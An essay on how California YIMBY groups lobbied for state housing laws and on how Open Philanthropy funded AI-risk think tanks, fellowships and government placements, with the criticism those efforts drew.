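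Brian Hanlon, who had begun in politics by protesting against evictions, was running the group's legal arm. By the account he gave Collier (2026) in *If YIMBY is winning in California, where are all the houses?*, they lost because the old law had too many loopholes. A sympathetic developer introduced him to some land-use lawyers, and he asked them what else was wrong with the act. He copied it into Microsoft Word, rewrote it and gave the result to an attorney, who rewrote it again. State Senator Nancy Skinner introduced the bill, SB 167, and Hanlon, who had no experience of lobbying, took the train from Oakland to Sacramento every week to argue for it. The bill passed in 2017.

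Hanlon decided that he could not keep this up alone. He told two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Zack Rosen, that a serious campaign would need lobbyists, a communications staff, a political action committee and a grassroots membership. The three founded California YIMBY, which had raised $500,000 by July 2017. According to The Real Deal's *California YIMBY's Brian Hanlon on what real estate insiders can do* (2017), nearly all of it came from the technology industry. Developers stood to gain most directly but stayed away. Hanlon thought they had worked under hostile councils for so long that they feared upsetting them. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, later recommended a $500,000 grant.

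Trauss's group split up in the same year. jeremyl's *Guide to California's YIMBY Movement* describes the division of labour that followed. YIMBY Action organises local chapters, which volunteers lead with help from paid staff. By early 2025 it had more than 54 chapters across the country, including 20 in California. YIMBY Law sues cities. California YIMBY works mainly on the legislature and asks the chapters to make phone calls when a bill needs them. California YIMBY had over 80,000 members by August 2022, according to EA Forum.

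Local clubs had been forming elsewhere, and hundreds of people came to the first national YIMBY conference in Boulder, Colorado, in 2016. At least six groups now work on housing bills in Sacramento, but jeremyl describes their joint response to the Los Angeles fires as duplicative and ineffective.

Hanlon put his money into lobbyists because he looks at politics in terms of who is organised. A standard model in political science focuses instead on the median voter, whose views sit in the middle. It holds that candidates move towards that voter, so changing policy means changing that voter's mind. Hanlon says money in California's state elections comes overwhelmingly from unions and business. The companies that build suburbs on open land are few and have a strong association. The firms that build within cities are small, numerous and in competition with one another, and "it's easier to organize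 10 people than 1000 people." Future tenants have no association. California YIMBY would speak for an interest that had no representation.

He also thinks legislators are better than their reputation. He found that most of the 120 in Sacramento want to improve their constituents' lives and will listen to an argument, while many of the advocates who lobby them will not listen to one.

Opinion research gives some support to this strategy. Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija (2024), in *What State Housing Policies*, found that allowing more market-rate housing has only middling public support, and that opponents care more about the issue than supporters do. A movement that tried to win over the median voter first might not have succeeded yet.

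### Why city councils refuse

Neighbours who would lose from a new building are often better placed to influence the council than the people who would live in it, even when the total gains exceed the losses. Suppose 50 households near a proposed block of 100 apartments each expect to lose the equivalent of $5,000 in parking, light and quiet, while the 100 households who would move in would each gain $10,000. The gains total $1 million and the losses $250,000. But the neighbours already know the building would affect them, and they live in the city and can easily attend the hearing. The future tenants don't yet know they would live there, and many of them vote in another town.

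Homeowners have another reason to turn up, because a house is usually the most valuable thing they own. Flint cites the economist William Fischel, who showed that worry about property values drives much of the resistance to growth.

Refusing new homes also makes sense for a city as a whole. New homes in one suburb lower rents slightly across the metropolitan area, but the traffic and crowded schools stay in that suburb. Los Angeles County has 88 cities, and each benefits most when the others build and it does not.

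If this account is right, voters should punish councillors who approve housing, but the evidence is mixed. Ouasbaa, Solé-Ollé and Viladecans-Marsal studied California councils from 1995 to 2019. They compared cities where a candidate with a real estate background narrowly won with cities where one narrowly lost, because the results of such close elections are nearly random. Electing such a candidate raised the number of homes approved during the term by 68%. The effect disappeared after one term, and voters did not retaliate.

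Many residents may therefore be indifferent to new building, in which case the hearing misrepresents opinion in the city. Connolly (2025) lists other reasons why some cities accept new homes, including renters who vote in local elections and the higher land values that denser zoning can bring to existing owners.

### What changes when the state decides

American cities have only the powers their states give them, so a legislature can override local zoning, which lawyers call preemption. This changes the calculation in the example above, because a state bill doesn't single out a building. A California senator represents nearly a million people, and the neighbours of any one site are a tiny fraction of them. Californianism argues that a voter who dislikes development will readily oppose an apartment block two miles away but will seldom ring a legislator about a bill. State action also removes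 a city's fear of being the only one to build, since neighbouring cities must change too.

Some of California's housing laws set a minimum that cities must allow, such as a backyard home on every lot. Others require "ministerial" approval, which means that officials must approve any project that complies with written rules, without a hearing where people could object.

A third kind of law sets housing targets. Since 1969 the state has required cities to plan for a certain number of homes, but for decades many submitted plans they had no intention of carrying out. According to Noahpinion, one city offered its City Hall as a housing site. Laws passed in 2017 tightened the process, and the state later set up a unit to enforce it. If a city has no valid plan, developers can use the "builder's remedy" to propose buildings that break its zoning, as long as they include some cheaper homes. Hanlon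 called it "the NIMBY sword of Damocles" in a remark quoted on California YIMBY's feed.

Backyard homes did best. Before the laws of 2016 and later, California permitted a few dozen a year by jeremyl's figures. It now builds more than 20,000 a year, and they make up over a fifth of the state's housing permits. SB 9, the 2021 law that allowed duplexes on most single-family lots, produced very little. Hanlon says he expected that. His group did not have the votes for a strong law, so it passed a weak one and planned to fix it later. An early law on backyard homes had also gone unused for more than thirty years before anyone fixed it.

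Cities have found ways around preemption. In Massachusetts, a 2021 law requires towns served by Boston's transit system to zone some land for apartments. Marblehead proposed zoning a golf course that nobody was likely to redevelop, and a planning board member conceded that this was the intention (Britschgi, 2026). San Francisco adopted a rezoning plan under state pressure, and by February 2026 it faced opposing lawsuits. KQED's *YIMBY Groups Sue San Francisco, Arguing Upzoning Doesn't Go Far Enough* reports that YIMBY Law thought the plan too weak to produce the required 36,000 homes, while plaintiffs in another suit argued that it would displace poorer tenants and small businesses.

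Some reformers doubt that forcing development on local areas is the best method. Works in Progress' *The NIMBY problem* proposes letting very small areas vote on development, so that residents who accept new buildings share in the profits and have a reason to outvote their most hostile neighbours.

### Three bills for taller buildings near transit

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco who later wrote bills on AI safety, tried three times to make cities allow apartment buildings near transit stops.

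| | SB 827 (2018) | SB 50 (2018–2020) | SB 79 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest height | 85 feet at first, 55 in the last version | 55 feet | 95 feet beside the busiest rail stations |
| Distance | Half a mile from rail, a quarter from frequent buses | The same, with no extra height near buses | Half a mile from rail or rapid bus stops, a quarter in small cities |
| Where it applied | Statewide | Statewide, with weaker rules in smaller counties | Eight urban counties |
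| Main concessions | Late limits on demolishing rental housing | Cheaper homes in larger projects, a five-year delay in neighbourhoods at risk of displacement, local alternative plans | Cheaper homes, union labour on the tallest buildings, local alternative plans, delays for some sites |
| Result | Died in its first committee | Three votes short in the Senate | Became law |

SB 827 had powerful supporters. Berkeley Daily Planet (2018), which was hostile to the bill, lists the state's realtors, its chamber of commerce, its building industry and more than 120 technology executives. The construction unions also backed the bill, although it set no labour rules. Cities and a large group of tenant and social justice organisations opposed it. Because the bill counted frequent bus stops as transit, it would have covered most of San Francisco. Wiener lowered the heights and dropped the extra height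 near buses, but by then his opponents had made up their minds.

With SB 50, Wiener tried to win over tenant groups. The bill protected buildings where tenants had recently lived and delayed the changes by five years in the most vulnerable neighbourhoods. These terms got it through the kind of committee that had rejected its predecessor. In January 2020 Wiener amended it to let cities write their own plans, provided they allowed as much housing. The Senate voted 18 to 15 in favour, but the bill failed because it needed 21 votes regardless of turnout, and several senators from Los Angeles did not support it.

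Unions became the main obstacle in the years that followed. New leaders of the building trades council wanted "skilled and trained" rules, which in practice mean an almost entirely union workforce. YIMBYs argued that much of the state had too few such workers to build anything. In 2022 the carpenters' union broke with the council over AB 2011, a bill allowing housing on commercial land, and accepted a milder rule that set a minimum wage. Econlib's *YIMBYs' Surprising Win in California* credits the bill's passage to the carpenters and a large service workers' union, which brought members to the capitol instead of just signing a letter.

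SB 79 drew on lessons from the earlier bills. According to ABAG's *Senate Bill 79 (2025)*, its rules cover only counties with more than 15 passenger rail stations, which excludes most of the state's 58 counties. It allows buildings up to 95 feet tall beside a subway station and, according to Manatt's *SB 79*, up to 160 homes per acre. The height limit falls to 65 feet at half a mile, and it is ten feet lower at each distance around light rail and rapid bus stops. Union rules apply only to buildings above 85 feet, so few projects faced much extra cost, and this limit moved the building trades council from opposition to neutrality. The Greenbelt Alliance, an environmental group, co-sponsored the bill.

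Over seven years, Wiener had reduced the area his proposals covered but kept the building heights they allowed. According to Davis Vanguard's *California's Housing Crisis Demands Bold Action, Say YIMBY Leaders*, SB 79 passed its first Senate vote with exactly 21 votes. That is the minimum for a majority, so he needed every concession he had made before then. The law took effect in most places on 1 July 2026. Cities may delay applying it to some sites for several years, and Hanlon doesn't expect it to apply in full until 2031.

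California YIMBY won a second large victory in 2025 with almost no concessions. The California Environmental Quality Act lets opponents challenge a project's environmental review in court, and they had long used it against apartments in built-up areas. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks proposed a simple exemption for such housing. Governor Gavin Newsom then insisted on putting it in the state budget, which surprised Wicks and Hanlon. Hanlon thinks the bill would have passed without Newsom's move, but in a weaker form. He also thinks it helped that *Abundance*, a bestseller by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson that blamed Democratic states for making it too hard to build, reached ambitious Democrats at the right time.

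### Other states and Congress

At least eight states have overridden local zoning in some substantial way since 2019. California YIMBY's summary of Stephen Menendian's history lists Oregon, California, Massachusetts, Washington, Montana, Maine and Vermont, and Texas joined them in 2025. Oregon was the first of them to end single-family-only zoning, with a 2019 law requiring its larger cities to allow up to four homes on a lot.

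The Texas laws weakened neighbours' power to block new housing. Until 2025, the owners of 20% of the land around a proposed rezoning could force the council to approve it by a three-quarters majority or not at all. The legislature raised that share to 60% where the change would allow more homes. It also required large cities to allow apartments on commercial land and small lots in new subdivisions. Nicole Nosek, who organised much of the campaign, had consulted for YIMBY Action and had once shared a three-bedroom Bay Area apartment with a family of three and another worker (The Texas Tribune, *Meet the Californian who pushed Texas lawmakers*, 2025).

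Her coalition stretched from Habitat for Humanity to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group. One participant, quoted in Market Urbanism (2025), said this was possible only because members "fixated dogmatically on the issues that united us". Slow Boring's *The power of a single-issue group* makes the same point about the whole country. Large reforms passed with support from both parties in Maine, Washington and Texas, but stalled without it in New York and Maryland. In 2023 New York's Democratic governor proposed growth targets for suburbs, and the legislature, which her party controlled, dropped them. These are only a few states, and heavily Democratic California passed SB 79, though narrowly, so support from both parties probably helps without being essential.

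YIMBYs disagree about whether to work only on housing. The law professors Chris Elmendorf and David Schleicher want the movement to take up transit, schools and public safety, because people who like cities are more willing to let them grow. Market Urbanism replies that a YIMBY party would lose, because housing reforms succeed when both parties back them. Slow Boring would welcome both narrow and broad organisations, and points out that successful housing bills get many votes from people who are not urbanists.

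In July 2025 a Senate committee unanimously approved the ROAD to Housing Act, which left zoning to states and cities but tried to influence them through model guidelines and grants. Congress passed a later version, the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, in 2026. President Trump declined to sign it in protest at the fate of a voter identification bill, and it became law on the night of 10 July when his ten days to veto it ran out. In *Landmark housing law takes effect without Trump's signature*, Once (2026) calls it the most consequential federal housing law in more than three decades.

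### What happened after upzoning

The effect of a zoning change is hard to measure. Cities often upzone when demand is already rising, so building would have increased anyway. Comparing rezoned streets with others in the same city is also unreliable, because a developer may move a project from one to the other, and the comparison then counts the same homes twice. If new homes lower rents across a region, rents will fall on both sides of the boundary and the comparison will show no effect on rents.

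The best evidence comes from Auckland, New Zealand, which in 2016 allowed denser housing on about three-quarters of its residential land. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips compared building permits on that land and on the rest, before and after the change. They estimated that it led to about 21,800 additional homes in five years, roughly 4% of the city's stock. Some projects may have simply moved from the rest of the city, so they also tested the estimate by assuming that building would have grown faster without the reform. The effect remained even when they assumed growth at more than four times the earlier trend.

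Greenaway-McGrevy then studied rents by comparing Auckland with a weighted mix of other New Zealand places whose rents had followed Auckland's before the reform. Six years after the reform, rents for three-bedroom homes in Auckland were between 22% and 35% lower than in the comparison group. The economists Cameron Murray and Tim Helm object that the earlier trend included a slump, so some of the building boom was ordinary recovery. Their criticism applies more to the estimate of how many homes the reform added than to the fact that builders moved quickly onto the land it opened.

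Minneapolis became famous for ending single-family-only zoning in a plan that took effect in 2020. The city had also been removing parking requirements and allowing apartments along main roads, and most of the new homes were in large buildings. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a research foundation, calculated that the city's housing stock grew by 12% between 2017 and 2022 while rents rose 1%. In the rest of Minnesota, the stock grew by 4% and rents by 14%. But Noahpinion reported in 2022 that, according to the Minneapolis Fed, housing in Minneapolis had grown no faster than in similar cities.

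Helena Gu and David Munro applied the imaginary-city method to Minneapolis and found rents at least 17% lower than they would have been without the zoning changes. They found no building boom and attributed the difference to weaker demand. This complicates the YIMBY account, because the pandemic and the unrest of 2020 could have weakened demand regardless of the zoning changes.

According to Pew, Austin added about 30% to its housing between 2015 and 2024, more than three times the national rate. The median rent fell from about $1,550 in late 2021 to about $1,300 in early 2026, even though the city kept adding people and jobs. This is good evidence that building many new homes lowers rents, but weak evidence about the effect of Austin's best-known reforms, which allowed three homes on a lot and ended parking requirements. Those reforms date only from late 2023, when much of the building was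 already under way.

In the broadest study, Christina Stacy, Yonah Freemark and colleagues at the Urban Institute used a computer search of newspaper articles from 2000 to 2019 to find zoning reforms in eight metropolitan areas, checked the results by hand and tracked the number of homes in each city. In their 2023 article in *Urban Studies*, they reported that loosening the rules was associated with a 0.8% increase in housing three to nine years later. Most of the added homes were at the expensive end of the market, and the researchers found no significant fall in rents, although tightening the rules was associated with higher rents.

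Four researchers associated with the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised the study in 2026. In *Reply to a Critique*, Stacy, Freemark and Lo (2026) answered that their critics had misunderstood parts of the method, but agreed that the field needs a common standard for what counts as a major reform. Differences in the scale of reform may explain much of the gap between 0.8% and Auckland's 4%, since few American cities have changed the rules on three-quarters of their residential land.

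Even a strong reform works slowly, because it only gives owners permission to build. An owner still has to want to sell, and a builder has to expect the rents to cover the land, the loan and the fees. Hanlon puts the cost of permission alone at up to $150,000 to $200,000 a home in some California cities. If a project borrows $5 million at 8% to pay its fees three years before the first tenant arrives, the interest adds about $1.3 million. To reduce this interest, California YIMBY sponsored a law that moved the fee payment to the end of construction.

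California's total housing permits have not risen much since 2017. Hanlon blames the collapse of single-family building after the Great Recession, which his group does little about, and new local costs such as a Los Angeles tax on large property sales. He says things would be worse without the laws he backed. Nobody can check that directly, and supporters of almost any disappointing policy could make the same claim. Hanlon expects little visible change in the next two years and a great deal within ten.

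### Tenant groups and supply sceptics

The most bitter opposition has come from people who also want lower rents. Damien Goodmon of the Crenshaw Subway Coalition in Los Angeles called SB 827 "a declaration of war on South LA". Tenant organisers there had already seen investors buy out Black and Latino neighbourhoods and expected developers to start where land was cheapest. In 2018 protesters carrying caution tape printed "No Displacement Zone" interrupted the YIMBYs' national conference in Boston. Hanlon replied early on that wealthy neighbourhoods had kept builders out for decades and pushed them into poorer ones, and he urged the protesters to march on the Westside of Los Angeles as well.

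Research since then has supported the YIMBYs on the narrow question of nearby rents. The economists Brian Asquith, Evan Mast and Davin Reed compared homes close to new apartment buildings in poorer areas with homes slightly farther away, and found that the new buildings lowered nearby rents by about 6%. New housing also helps more slowly through what economists call filtering, in which well-off tenants move out of older homes and poorer tenants move in. One study that Flint cites found that nearly half of the rentals poorer families could afford in 2013 had housed richer people in 1985. Because filtering can take decades, it does little to help a family facing a rent increase now.

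A second complaint is that upzoning enriches property owners. San Francisco's planning department observed that SB 827 would give them enormous value and require nothing in return. Many cities now respond with inclusionary rules, which require new buildings to include a share of cheaper homes, but requiring too many can stop construction. Suppose a plot is worth $2 million as it stands, and upzoning would let a builder put up 20 apartments and pay $3 million for the land. If two of the apartments must rent cheaply, at a loss of $300,000 each, the builder can still offer $2.4 million, and the owner sells. If four must, the offer falls to $1.8 million, so the owner keeps the plot and the apartments aren't built.

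Hanlon dislikes even moderate versions of the rules because they let a city claim to help the poor without spending money. He would rather raise taxes to pay for housing vouchers. The Minneapolis council chose to require cheaper homes, and its president at the time, Lisa Bender, said it would not have upzoned without that requirement.

Critics also object to the movement's funding. In *Tech Execs and Venture Capitalists Spend Big to Help California YIMBY*, written for the tenants' campaign Housing Is A Human Right, McDonald counts $424,230 in donations from technology executives and investors to California YIMBY's political fund in 2023 and 2024, and accuses the group of using the money to defeat tenant protections. Hanlon told The Real Deal in 2017 that he supported tenant protection laws. In Collier's interview nine years later, he said some of the anti-demolition rules that tenant groups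 want are unworkable.

Other sceptics agree that zoning matters but deny that reforming it is enough. *Post-Neoliberal Housing Policy* (2025) argues for taxes, consumer rules and antimonopoly law alongside zoning reform. Washington, D.C., upzoned and then built a great deal, but Brian Shearer of Vanderbilt University gives most of the credit to the city's own housing programmes, according to Britschgi (2025). A 2018 Federal Reserve paper by Elliot Anenberg and Edward Kung found that a modest increase in a city's housing would barely lower its rents. The usual answer, which the Seattle researcher Dan Bertolet gave Flint, is that poorer households will always need subsidies, but a city that builds more has to pay for fewer subsidies.

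*The Folk Economics of Housing* (Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija, 2025) reports that only a minority of urban and suburban residents thought a large increase in their region's housing would lower prices or rents. Most had given the question little thought, and their answers changed from one survey to the next, but they consistently blamed developers and landlords. Large majorities in both parties preferred price controls and restrictions on the two groups to anything the YIMBYs had passed.

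## How AI risk funders built careers and placed people in institutions

Unlike housing advocates, who hired lobbyists to pass particular bills, people who feared advanced AI in the 2010s had no bill to promote, and few officials would have given them a hearing. Their donors funded careers instead, through research posts, think tanks and fellowships. Some of the people who passed through these took jobs in AI companies, government departments and congressional offices, so officials could hear about AI risk from a colleague.

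Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which also backed California YIMBY. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the foundation's funds. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

### From forum readers to grant-makers

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a group that recommends charities. In 2012 GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, published a post on LessWrong explaining why he would not recommend donations to Yudkowsky's institute. He disputed its arguments and doubted that it was competent to act on them. Four years later he wrote that he now took the risk much more seriously, and Open Philanthropy made it a priority. By then the staff included Luke Muehlhauser, who had run Yudkowsky's institute until 2015. Muehlhauser went on to lead Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance, according to *RAND Corporation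 — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, a record published by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a small non-profit, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. Open Philanthropy also funded the community that supplied recruits. It gave $23.2 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes a movement for doing as much good as possible with limited resources, and $1.1 million for *Asterisk*, a quarterly journal on related subjects.

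### A think tank for Washington

In January 2019 the foundation recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. Muehlhauser investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that national security officials often mistake technological superiority for security, when staying ahead of a rival does nothing to prevent accidents and can speed up an arms race. It does not mention extinction. The foundation expected governments to act on AI eventually and wanted their advisers to understand these dangers first. One of the centre's goals was to prepare staff and students for "key roles within the policy community".

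CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence services' research agency, so officials already trusted him. He had also worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and published a 2007 paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. His founding team included a former CIA analyst, a former federal judge and Helen Toner, who came from Open Philanthropy. Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021. In November 2023 she voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

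Open Philanthropy said it might be too early for the grant to produce useful advice, and that drawing attention to AI could bring regulation too soon. It also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in March 2021, and in August the foundation gave CSET another $38.9 million. Together with an $8 million grant in January 2021, this brought its total support to $101.9 million in under three years.

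In 2022 Matheny became head of the RAND Corporation, a much older think tank with close ties to the military. The foundation then began giving RAND money for him to spend as he saw fit. The first gift, $5.5 million in April 2023, paid for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Another $10.5 million followed that October, partly for a centre on China. Including three later gifts, RAND received at least $27 million for work on technology and security, and Open Philanthropy gave it another $14 million for biosecurity.

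### Fellowships

While recruiting for CSET in 2019, the political scientist Remco Zwetsloot met many people who understood AI but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and he knew of few programmes that could train them. Open Philanthropy first ran a fellowship itself, with Zwetsloot in charge. It spent $2,869,940 on the 2022 group of 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each, including training and running costs. Ten went to think tanks and other non-profits, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate, including one to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich.

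Zwetsloot then turned the programme into an independent non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training in policy-making. They talk to possible host offices until they and an office choose each other, then work there full time for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates earned $70,000, far less than AI companies pay. Zwetsloot did not want higher pay to attract people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

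Fellows' later careers matter more than the placements themselves, since someone who returns to industry after a year has little lasting effect on policy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that Horizon has placed more than 50 fellows and that everyone who finished has stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, but it conceded that it was too early to be confident about the effect on careers. Applicants may also have gone into government anyway.

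### Named appointments

Matheny's time in the White House gave CSET its best-documented placement. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how he brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it monthly, so taxpayers, rather than the foundation, paid for his government work. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Many security officials wanted those limits for military reasons, so concern about AI risk alone does not explain the policy.

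Paul Christiano came more directly from the forums. He wrote for LessWrong, helped to invent OpenAI's method of training chatbots on human ratings, and then founded a non-profit to study how to control advanced AI. In March 2024 news spread that he was about to join the new US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* (2024), a hostile article, relayed a report of a staff revolt over his appointment and emphasised his estimate that human-level AI would bring a 50% chance of doom. The Commerce Department made him the institute's head of AI safety in April. Few people had his technical record, so he would have been a plausible choice even without a network of donors.

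Britain relied less on fellowships than on the personal access of investors whom ministers already took seriously. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the leading AI firms, helped design the government's Frontier AI Taskforce in spring 2023, according to TIME. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The official statement, reproduced on the EA Forum as *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI*, listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. Sunak's government then chose Ian Hogarth, a venture capitalist who had warned publicly of a race to "God-like AI", to chair the taskforce.

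Byline Times (2023) questioned the taskforce's links to effective altruism and asked whether public money was serving private interests. The government answered that Hogarth was responsible for identifying and dealing with any conflicts of interest. Critics could later cite Sunak's own career as well. In September 2025 ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, wrote to him about a paid post as senior adviser to Anthropic (*Business Appointment Application*, 2025). The job came two years after the meeting, so it is poor evidence about what persuaded him in 2023.

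### Grants for housing and monetary policy

Open Philanthropy also funded the other two causes, with less money and different methods. The table includes only grants I was sure I hadn't counted twice, so each total is a minimum. The AI total excludes grants to OpenAI, grants to the effective altruism groups and grants for biosecurity.

| Field | Main recipients | Total counted | What the money paid for |
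|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | CSET, RAND, the 2022 fellowship | $131.8 million | Research posts, training, placements |
| Monetary policy | Dezernat Zukunft, Employ America, the Fed Up campaign | $22.6 million | Think tanks and public pressure for looser policy |
| Housing | California YIMBY and smaller groups | $6.8 million | Lobbying, organising, lawsuits |

The housing money mattered more to its recipients than its size suggests. California YIMBY's tax filings show $9.9 million in grants from 2020 to 2024, including $5.8 million from the foundation's political arm. Smaller grants went to groups such as YIMBY Law, which received $180,000 over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Abundant Housing LA — Lawmaker Engagement*. The foundation didn't need to train housing experts for government, because legislators could already vote on the bills.

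In monetary policy, Open Philanthropy tried public pressure. It gave $750,000 towards the 2015 budget of Fed Up, a coalition of unions and community groups that wanted the Fed to keep interest rates low. That year the campaign met ten of the twelve regional Fed presidents and brought about 100 people to Jackson Hole to protest. *Center for Popular Democracy — Fed Up Campaign (2016)* explains why Open Philanthropy gave more. The foundation thought the Fed had done too little after 2008, partly because of what the public considered permissible, and named NGDP level targets among the options the Fed had passed up. It hoped for louder support for stimulus in the next recession, but called the grant "unusually risky" and thought it fairly unlikely to change policy.

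Open Philanthropy talked to Scott Sumner twice, but none of the 25 monetary and fiscal grants it lists from 2018 onwards went to his programme. Nearly half of that money, $8.7 million, went to Dezernat Zukunft, a German think tank. Sumner's funding came from his readers. In 2014 he asked them for $31,500 to set up a small market in NGDP futures, and they pledged more than that within a day or two, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Scott Sumner, October 3, 2014* (2014). One reader, the Silicon Valley entrepreneur Kenneth Duda, then paid for a monetary policy programme at the Mercatus Center. Sumner announced in The Money Illusion's *My new career* that he was giving up teaching to direct it, but he did not disclose how much Duda gave. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Scott Sumner, June 3, 2015* (2015), he suggested that somebody fund a similar programme on the centre-left.

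After inflation rose in 2021, *Critique of OpenPhil's macroeconomic policy advocacy*, a 2022 post on the EA Forum, argued that the foundation's grants that year had encouraged loose policy when extra stimulus was adding few jobs and a lot of inflation. The post quotes the foundation's chief executive as saying that it "might've played a small role" in the shift towards looser policy. Policy did move the way the grantees wanted, but the federal stimulus ran to trillions of dollars and had many supporters more powerful than they were. Alexander Berger, one of the foundation's leaders, had already said it expected to find better opportunities elsewhere, according to *Two tentative concerns about OpenPhil's Macroeconomic Stabilization Policy work*. The foundation later made exit grants to Employ America, Dezernat Zukunft and the organisation behind Fed Up.

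### Politico's investigation

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Fortune). Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was running the Senate's inquiry into AI regulation. His three main allies on it, Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow funded by the foundation. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a plan to license AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

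Critics quoted in Politico feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. Lazzaro saw the arrangement as Silicon Valley trying to sway the government from the inside. She described the influence as covert, although the foundation's 2022 grant page lists every fellow and host.

Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows work on, and refuses money from donors who want particular policies. One fellow had helped to run the federal programme that sent out free Covid tests and masks. Other donors had used similar methods. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, describes how Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office through his philanthropy.

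These replies address whether donors gave orders, but a donor can also influence an office by choosing which kinds of expert to train. The Washington Examiner makes a similar point, that donors often back people who already agree with them. It is harder to establish whether other views lost out. Fellows did not necessarily take anyone's place, because they added staff to offices that were short of technical expertise. But senators have limited time for AI, and a fellow can affect how they spend it.

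As the taskforce started work, the British government disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had looked at how public bodies use algorithms. But The Record reported that ministers had been losing interest in the centre's original purpose through several changes of government, so the taskforce was probably not the only cause.

Some critics take the long-term risks seriously but want a different balance. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, objects to making human-level AI the sole focus while existing systems already need governing.

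### Whether companies invented the fear

In April 2026 the same organisation published a harsher criticism. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. Cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives respond by talking about future catastrophe, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. He points out that no executive who signed the March 2023 letter paused anything. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence warning from that May and moments later praised American companies' voluntary rules.

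Concern about AI risk predates DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021). By 2009, people in Yudkowsky's circle were already arguing about whether to devote their careers to the problem. When the research project AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This concern also helped create the companies. DeepMind's founders approached Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, and OpenAI's founders presented it as a safer alternative to leaving the technology to one firm.

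Kayser-Bril's main claim is consistent with this history, because he accuses the companies of exploiting the idea, which they could do without having invented it. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked than that they had a secret plan. But his account of the two letters is weak. Non-profits published both, and the heads of the leading companies signed only the one from May. He also says that official documents of the time left out such dangers, but the White House's 2016 report on AI discussed runaway machine intelligence and concluded that it should have little effect on current policy.

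Recent lobbying also fits his theory poorly. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes Leading the Future, a network of political funds that campaigns against AI laws and is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that industry-backed funds call AI safety advocates "doomers" who obstruct American progress. Companies that relied on fear of extinction to avoid regulation would have little reason to ridicule that fear. However, they may have found it useful in 2023, when it led to voluntary promises, and changed their minds once it led to bills.

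In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz claimed that large AI companies were using fellows inside the Biden administration to advance an "anti-competitive agenda". In his account the companies gain from regulation, whereas Kayser-Bril argues that they gain from avoiding it. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now warns about AI, told the Inquirer that safety advocates are not trying to help the companies, though he thinks many are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

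### Few donors and a change of government

When Buchanan went to the White House, CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy. With so few donors, one donor's investments can cast doubt on everyone they fund. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, in early 2021. By 2025 his stake was worth roughly $500 million, and he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Anthropic had by then urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls Buchanan had worked on. Nothing suggests that Buchanan designed them for Anthropic's benefit, but critics could now point out that he came from a think tank funded by an Anthropic investor.

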